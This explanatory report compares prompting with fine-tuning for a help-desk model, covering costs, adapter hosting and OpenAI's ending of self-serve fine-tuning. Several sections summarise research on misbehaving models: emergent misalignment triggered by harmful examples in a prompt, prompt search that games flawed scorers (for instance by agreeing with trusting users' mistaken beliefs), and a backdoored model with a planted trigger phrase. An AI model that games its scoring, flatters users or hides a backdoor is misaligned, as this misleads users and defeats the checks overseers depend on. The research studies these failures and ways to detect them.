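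If a help desk's old tickets contain curt replies, an inoculation prompt could describe the assistant as impatient with staff. The model might then learn the ticket categories without the curt tone. The firm would then need to test the model with the exact system prompt it plans to use, because even a harmless sentence in that prompt could bring the tone back.

### Bad examples in a prompt

Afonin and colleagues found that bad examples in a prompt, like fine-tuning on bad examples, can affect a model's answers outside the task. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested when this happens. They put eight harmful answers about risky investments or extreme sports in the prompt, then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a set of 64 other questions.

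Liu and colleagues found that presenting the answers as earlier replies by the assistant, rather than as documents to consult, raised the share of misaligned responses by 30.0 percentage points for investments and 31.6 for sports. With documents, the share stayed below 1%. The gap hardly changed when they removed every question related to money, danger, health or crime.

Asking the model to continue in the style of the documents removed this protection, and the share of misaligned responses for investments rose from 0% to 68.0%. The same request with harmless documents had no such effect. This misalignment therefore requires both bad content and some sign that the model should continue the pattern.

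The effect was weaker in Grok 4.1 and absent in GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5. For Gemini, a system prompt that described the examples as untrusted evidence reduced the rate from 40–56% to zero, although Liu and colleagues didn't test the prompt against attackers who adapt.

A prompt can also cause emergent misalignment, with only eight examples. The fine-tuning experiments used thousands of examples and mostly older models, so comparing the rates doesn't show which method is riskier. The clearer difference is that a prompt is easier to undo, since bad examples stop affecting the model once they are gone from the conversation. A help desk that retrieves old tickets for its prompt should check the replies in them for quality, and label them as reference material if it doesn't want the model to copy their style.

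### Reading prompts and inspecting weights

A colleague can review a prompt before it is used, compare it with the last version and object to a sentence. The review shows what the developer asked for, but not how the prompt will affect the model's behavior. The sentence about truth-seeking looks harmless, and only testing the inoculated model reveals its effect.

Prompts written by automatic search are a harder case, because the search may find a way to score well without doing the task properly. Biddulph and Carroll tested whether such prompts state the trick explicitly by running GEPA, the prompt search method described earlier, on three tasks with faulty scoring. In one, the assistant was rewarded for agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs only if the user was trusting rather than skeptical.

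GEPA's prompts usually described the exploit in plain words. One instructed the model to check a user's history for signs of trust and then either confirm or debunk the user's suspicion. Models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit the same faults mentioned them less consistently in their written reasoning. When Biddulph and Carroll deleted the offending instructions from the prompts, cheating generally fell and real performance improved.

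*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, Biddulph's summary of the work, lists three limitations. On two of the three tasks, no prompt scored as high as reinforcement learning. If a model already cheats without being told to, the optimized prompt may not describe the trick, because the model doesn't need the instruction. Some phrases left in the prompts after the deletions still encouraged cheating indirectly.

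Prompt search can also game a score in less obvious ways, such as by adding restrictions that the task doesn't need. *PrefPO* (2026) used a language model to look for such gaming in prompts for a test of instruction following. The model flagged 86% of the prompts from a search method called TextGrad and 37% of those from PrefPO, the paper's own method. It also flagged 12.8% of the original prompts, so some flags are probably false alarms. A reviewer can at least see the added restrictions and remove them.

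Developers can't read a weight change as they can a prompt. They can read the training data, but harmless data may have harmful effects, as the artistic tastes example shows. Safety tests can also miss harmful behavior. Qi and colleagues built a model with a planted trigger phrase. In an ordinary safety test, it gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of harmful requests, but this rose to 63.3% when the phrase was present.

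Comparing a model's internal states before and after training can show some of what changed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that training on a narrow topic leaves readable traces in these states. The toxic-character feature that Wang and colleagues found distinguished their misaligned models from the aligned ones and sometimes became more active before the models' answers showed a problem. Some reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

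Like steering, these methods need access to the model's internals. They are better at revealing a topic or general character than a specific rule. For example, they might show that a model was trained on IT tickets, or that its tone has become hostile, but not whether its replies will promise a repair by Friday.

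## What each method requires and costs

To write a prompt, a developer needs access to a model and some sample inputs to test the prompt on. Fine-tuning also requires training data, computing power, skilled labor and a model that the developer is allowed to train. The fee for the training run is often the smallest expense.

### What a developer needs

Vendors of closed models don't release the weights, so developers can fine-tune these models only if the vendor sells training as a service. With an open model, developers can download the weights and train on their own or rented hardware, or pay a service to train it.

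The methods also differ in the data they need. For the help desk, a firm would have to supply roughly this:

| Method | Data | Main work for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Category definitions and a few sample replies | Writing clear definitions |
| Prompt search | Tickets and a scoring program | Deciding what counts as a good answer |
| Supervised fine-tuning | From about 50 approved answers to many thousands | Checking old labels and replies |
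| Preference training | Thousands of pairs of answers | Comparing answers |
| Reinforcement learning | Tickets and a scoring program | Closing loopholes in the scoring |
| Context distillation | Old tickets and a prompt that works | Getting the prompt right first |

A stronger model can draft replies, but only the firm's own staff can say what "Internal Project" means there. Checking 2,000 old tickets at a minute each takes 33 hours. The fine-tuned model learns from any errors they miss, and those errors also distort the test results. If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%.

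Every method needs test tickets that were not used in training or prompt search. For a model that is right 90% of the time, 200 tickets give a margin of error of about 4.2 percentage points, and 1,000 give 1.9. To compare a prompted model with a tuned one, a developer should run both on the same tickets and count the tickets that only one model gets right. Suppose that, out of 500 tickets, only the tuned model is right on 25 and only the prompted model is right on 15. The tuned model leads by 2 points, but two equally good models would split those 40 tickets at least this unevenly about 15% of the time.

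The hardware needed depends mostly on memory. Under the assumptions used earlier for a single matrix, full fine-tuning takes 14 bytes per weight, or 112 GB for a model with 8 billion weights, which is too much for one 80 GB graphics processor (GPU). Training a rank-16 LoRA adapter instead takes about 17 GB, or about 5 GB if the base model is compressed to four bits per weight. All three totals exclude the memory for intermediate results.

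The cost of skilled labor is harder to estimate. Jeremy Howard, who helped establish the practice of fine-tuning language models, said in 2023 that he had found nobody who felt they knew how to do it properly. Services now handle much of the routine work. Together AI's *Fine-tuning quickstart* shows developers how to prepare data, train a LoRA adapter for Qwen3.5 9B and evaluate it. It also includes instructions that a coding agent can use to write the training code. Somebody still has to notice when the data is bad or the tuned model has lost an ability that the tests don't cover.

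### Prices for small, medium and large jobs

Tinker, the training service from Thinking Machines, charges by the token. Huynh (2026), in *Tinker Model Pricing*, worked out the cost of three typical supervised jobs, and the prices in Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* from November 2026 still give the same results. The last row applies the November price to the largest model on the list:

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Price per million | Training fee |
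|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 8 billion | 50 million | $0.44 | $22 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 35 billion, 3 billion used per token | 100 million | $1.18 | $118 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 397 billion, 17 billion used per token | 50 million | $6.60 | $330 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion, 104 billion used per token | 50 million | $32.00 | $1,600 |

Most of the larger models use only part of their weights to process each token. Tinker sets their prices by the size of that part, so training the 35-billion-weight model costs less than three times as much per token as training the 8-billion-weight one.

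Renting a GPU can be cheaper still. Huynh estimates that an A100, an older data-center GPU, handles 14 million training tokens per hour for an 8-billion-weight model and rents for $1.30 an hour. The small job would take under four hours and cost less than $5. But the firm also pays for the GPU when it sits idle, such as during debugging, whereas Tinker charges only for tokens processed. Huynh says renting is cheaper once the GPU is busy 40–50% of the time. His own figures for the same model put the break-even point lower, at about 21%, where the rental cost per million tokens rises from $0.093 at full use to $0.44. He works for Beam, which rents out GPUs, so he has an interest in the comparison.

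Reinforcement learning costs more because the model must generate attempts, called rollouts, before training on them. Tiwari and colleagues' CodeIO run used about 280,000 rollouts. If each had 1,000 tokens, generating them and training on them would cost about $290 with Qwen3 8B and about $16,000 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, not counting the fee for processing the problems as input.

### The break-even point for a help desk

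Since a tuned model can do with a shorter prompt, it may save money on every call. The number of calls needed to repay the investment is

break-even calls = cost of training and testing / saving per call

Suppose the help desk's prompt has grown to 3,000 tokens of definitions, rules and sample tickets, and that a tuned model would need only 200. A ticket has 100 tokens and a reply 40. GPT-4.1 makes a convenient example because OpenAI's *Pricing* from September 2026 lists the original and tuned versions together:

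| Price per million tokens | GPT-4.1 | Tuned GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | $2.00 | $3.00 |
| Cached input | $0.50 | $0.75 |
| Output | $8.00 | $12.00 |

Running a tuned GPT-4.1 thus costs 50% more per token. For GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, the surcharge is 100%.

The investment is about $5,000. Labor accounts for $4,800, assuming 80 hours of work at $60 an hour, including the 33 hours of checking tickets. Each training run makes three passes through 2,000 examples of 340 tokens each, or about 2 million tokens, which cost $51 at OpenAI's price of $25 per million. Four runs with different settings cost about $200.

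Cached input is text at the start of a prompt that the vendor's software has recently processed and can reuse. OpenAI gives this discount only on prompts of 1,024 tokens or more, so the short prompt doesn't qualify. Here are the results:

| | Long prompt, per 1,000 tickets | Tuned model, per 1,000 tickets | Saving | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the cache discount | $6.52 | $1.38 | $5.14 | 970,000 tickets |
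| With the cache discount | $2.02 | $1.38 | $0.64 | 7.8 million tickets |

A help desk with 5,000 tickets a month would take 16 years to break even without the discount and 130 years with it. Almost all of the cost it has to recover is labor. If the only cost were the $51 for a single training run, it would break even after 9,900 tickets, or two months.

The surcharge also makes the saving sensitive to the length of the reply. With caching, the saving in dollars per million tickets is

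3,000 × 0.50 − 200 × 3 − 100 × (3 − 2) − 40 × (12 − 8) = 640

The last term grows with every token of output. At 200 tokens per reply instead of 40, it reaches 800 and the saving is zero.

Prompting a newer model can cost less than using the tuned GPT-4.1. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as its replacement, and in late September listed Luna's prices per million tokens as $0.10 for input, $0.01 for cached input and $0.50 for output. With the full 3,000-token prompt, 1,000 tickets cost $0.33 without caching and $0.06 with it, compared with $1.38 for the tuned model. The firm would therefore not recover the cost of tuning at any volume. If Luna also wrote 500 tokens of reasoning per ticket, that would add $0.25 per 1,000 tickets, and Luna would still cost less. The firm would still have to check that Luna sorts its tickets as accurately as the tuned model.

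### How caching shrinks the saving

A cache can reuse only the part of a prompt that exactly matches an earlier prompt from the start. The developer should therefore put the fixed instructions first and the ticket last, because a different date or employee name near the top would stop the software from reusing anything after it.

The 2,800 tokens that tuning might remove from the help-desk prompt cost very different amounts on current models. This table uses OpenAI's September prices and the November prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and from Thinking Machines:

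| Model | Cost of 2,800 tokens over 1,000 calls | The same, cached | Cached calls needed to save $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $28.00 | $2.80 | 1.8 million |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $22.40 | $0.56 | 8.9 million |
| GPT-6 Sol | $5.60 | $0.56 | 8.9 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $5.60 | $0.28 | 18 million |
| Inkling 2 Small | $0.84 | $0.08 | 60 million |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.28 | $0.03 | 179 million |

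Inkling 2 Small is the only one of these models that Thinking Machines lists for training. The other rows show how much a shorter prompt would save if a developer could tune those models without a surcharge.

The discount depends on how often tickets arrive. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and twice the input price to store it for an hour. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, with its input price of $2 per million tokens, writing to the five-minute cache costs $2.50 and reading from it costs $0.10. If a share h of calls finds the prompt in the cache, the average price is

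0.10 × h + 2.50 × (1 − h)

This comes to $0.34 at 90% and $1.30 at 50%. Below about 21%, the cache costs more than it saves. A desk with one ticket every ten minutes would miss the five-minute cache almost every time and would do better to pay for the one-hour cache. OpenAI and Anthropic also halve their prices for batches of requests that can wait, which suits overnight sorting but not a request from an employee who can't log in.

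Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning, reports that tuning cut prompts from 800–1,200 tokens to 200–400 and reduced running costs by 30–50%. It doesn't say whether the original prompts got a cache discount. If they didn't, caching might have saved much of that money without any training.

Falling prices are another risk for an investment that takes years to pay off. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna in September 2026, it priced them at half their predecessors' prices or less (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). Each halving of the price doubles the number of calls still needed to break even.

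Tuning can save more when it lets a small model replace an expensive one. With the prompt cached, GPT-6 Astra costs $6.00 per 1,000 help-desk tickets. A tuned Inkling 2 Small with a short prompt would cost about $0.08 at Thinking Machines' prices, and the savings would cover the upfront investment after roughly 810,000 tickets. This comparison applies only if cheaper prompted models such as Luna can't do the job.

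Accuracy can affect total cost more than any of these token prices do. If a misfiled ticket wastes five minutes of staff time at $60 an hour, it costs $5. Raising accuracy by one percentage point saves $0.05 per ticket, about ten times as much as the shorter prompt saves on GPT-4.1 without caching. A $5,000 investment would pay for itself after 100,000 tickets, or after 20,000 if accuracy rose by five points.

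### Many adapters on one server

Hosting can cost far more than training. At Huynh's price, renting an A100 all month costs about $950. Processing that month's 5,000 tickets on GPT-6 Luna would cost $1.65, even without caching. A firm with so few tickets can't justify its own GPU for one tuned model, but many firms can share a GPU if their adapters fit the same base model.

An 8-billion-weight model takes about 16 GB of memory at two bytes per weight, so 100 fully fine-tuned versions take about 1.6 TB. A rank-16 adapter for such a model takes about 0.1 GB, so one copy of the base model and 100 adapters need about 26 GB, which fits on a single GPU. DigitalOcean, a cloud provider, puts typical adapters at 10 to 100 MB and says one GPU can serve hundreds of tuned versions.

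Sharing also saves time. To write one token, a GPU has to read all the model's weights from its memory, and that reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Serving software therefore handles many requests together, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. It can't do this when every request uses a different full model. With adapters, the output of a layer for request i is

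W × xᵢ + (α / r) × Bᵢ × Aᵢ × xᵢ

The matrix W is the same for every customer, so the software can compute the first term for all requests at once. Only the small second term differs between customers.

An A100 GPU reads about 2 terabytes per second from its memory, so reading a 16 GB model takes 8 milliseconds. Generating one token for each of 32 customers with separate models would take 256 milliseconds, even if all the models fitted in memory. If the customers share a base model, the GPU reads that 16 GB once, plus about 3 GB of adapters, which takes less than 10 milliseconds in total.

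The remaining difficulty is computing 32 small corrections efficiently, since launching a separate calculation for each would leave most of the GPU idle. In *Punica* (2023), Chen, Ye and colleagues wrote a GPU program that collects the matrices that a mixed batch of requests needs and computes all their corrections together. Their system produced 12 times as much text as the serving systems they compared it with and added 2 milliseconds per token. Widely used serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang can now run adapters this way.

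This is why some vendors can host a tuned model without an hourly charge. Fireworks AI's *Deployment costs* describes free hosting for up to 100 tuned models on shared servers, with customers paying only for the tokens they use. A dedicated server is still charged by the hour. Weights & Biases' *Introducing Serverless LoRA Inference* describes loading the adapter when a request arrives, so a developer can switch to a new version by changing a version number. The help desk could host separate adapters for IT, personnel and purchasing this way.

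Shared hosting limits which base models a customer can choose. A vendor can share a base model only among customers who use it, so these services support a limited list. Thinking Machines offers shared hosting only for its three Inkling models, and only as a test version. A developer who merges an adapter into the model's weights or uses full fine-tuning loses the benefit of sharing.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

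A tuned model also lasts only as long as someone is willing to run it. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* from August 2026 and a version of the same page from November:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 7, 2026 | Organizations that have never fine-tuned can't start |
| July 2, 2026 | Organizations that haven't used a tuned model in the past 60 days can't start new jobs |
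| October 23, 2026 | Tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini shut down |
| January 6, 2027 | Nobody can start new jobs |
| January 14, 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their tuned versions |

OpenAI had promised that tuned models would keep working until their base models retired. The larger GPT-4.1 models had no retirement date in August, but on October 14 OpenAI gave three months' notice for them. However, the November page sets a minimum of six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. A customer who trains a GPT-4.1 model on the last permitted day will have eight days to use it. Every model on OpenAI's September list of tunable models will have shut down by January 14, though some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep a retired model running.

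OpenAI says it is ending self-serve fine-tuning because developers need it less. In an email to customers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), it said that newer models follow instructions and formats much better and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". The help-desk calculation supports the claim about cost, at least at OpenAI's own prices. But OpenAI set those prices and never offered fine-tuning for its newest models, so its own choices may partly explain the falling demand. One developer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* suspected that OpenAI was short of GPUs, though OpenAI hasn't said so.

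Sawers reports that Laurie Voss of Arize thinks a few companies with their own machine-learning teams train models more than ever, while most developers now improve the prompts, tools and tests around a fixed model. Arize sells software for monitoring such systems, and Sawers writes for Tessl, which sells tools for managing the contents of coding agents' prompts. Both firms gain if developers prefer prompting.

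### What other providers offer

Like OpenAI, Databricks has left the managed fine-tuning business. The *Tutorial* for its service now carries a notice that the service has ended, and directs customers to rented GPUs where they can run their own training.

Microsoft continues to offer fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through Foundry, its cloud platform. Under its early 2026 schedule, customers can train GPT-4.1 until the base model retires and run the tuned model for another year. Tuned GPT-4o models can run until March 31, 2027. A firm that needs time to replace a tuned GPT-4.1 may therefore get more time at Microsoft, but it would still be investing in a model from 2025. Sawers reported in May 2026 that Google also offered tuning for Gemini, and Amazon's cloud for some of Anthropic's Claude models.

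Tinker has a wider choice of recent models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but it replaces them quickly. It became generally available on December 12, 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). On June 12, 2026, it retired all its Llama models and most of its Qwen3 models, for both training and use. In July it raised its prices by about 50% for generated text and 10% for training. Thinking Machines' *Model Deprecations* advises customers not to depend on any one model.

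The customer can switch providers because Tinker's adapters come in a standard format. Huynh notes that a developer can export one and run it elsewhere, though code written for Tinker's training commands would need rewriting. The new provider must offer the same base model, and hosts of open models retire them too. Fireworks AI promises at least two weeks' notice before it removes a model from its shared servers.

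The firm can protect itself from such decisions only by keeping a copy of the weights on hardware it owns or rents. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model, and an adapter made for it will keep working. But the firm must pay for the hardware, security updates and repairs, and its model falls further behind newer ones every year.

### Retraining for a new base model

A prompt is text, so a developer can give it to any model, but an adapter is a correction to one particular set of weights. Its matrix A responds to certain directions in a layer's input, and those directions mean something different in a newly trained model.

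The adapter in the earlier example has A = (1, 3, −1). If a ticket about a printer gives the old layer the input u = (0, 1, 0), A · u is 3. If the new model represents the same ticket as u = (0, 0, 1), A · u is −1, and the adapter pushes the output the opposite way. The adapter's matrices may also not fit the new model, for example if its layers take 5,120 numbers instead of 4,096. If the new model is a lightly updated version of the old one, the adapter might still help, but the firm would have to test it first.

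In 2025, Apple began to let developers train adapters for the language model of about 3 billion weights that runs on its phones and computers. According to Apple's developer documentation, each adapter works with only one version of the model. Apple updates the model along with its operating systems, so developers had to train a new adapter for every new version. Since users update at different times, an app also had to deliver the right adapter, about 160 MB in size, to each device.

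The help desk has to break even before its tuned model is retired. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 version dates from April 14, 2025, and will have lasted 21 months when it is retired. A firm that tuned it on the first day would have needed 46,000 tickets a month to recover $5,000 without caching, and 370,000 with caching.

A prompt also needs retesting when the model changes, because its wording and layout may not suit the new model. OpenAI advises developers to run representative requests through both models and compare the outputs, speed and cost before switching. For the help desk, running 500 test tickets with the long prompt would cost about $0.17 on GPT-6 Luna. Reading the replies and correcting the prompt might take a day.

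Vendors sometimes retire tools for prompting as well. OpenAI set November 30, 2026, as the shutdown date for its stored, reusable prompts and told developers to move the text into their own code. Moving the text takes far less effort than replacing a tuned model.

A firm that fine-tunes can retrain for less if it keeps its training examples, test tickets and settings. If the work then takes 20 hours instead of 80, retraining costs about $1,400, and the break-even point at GPT-4.1's uncached prices falls from 970,000 tickets to about 270,000.
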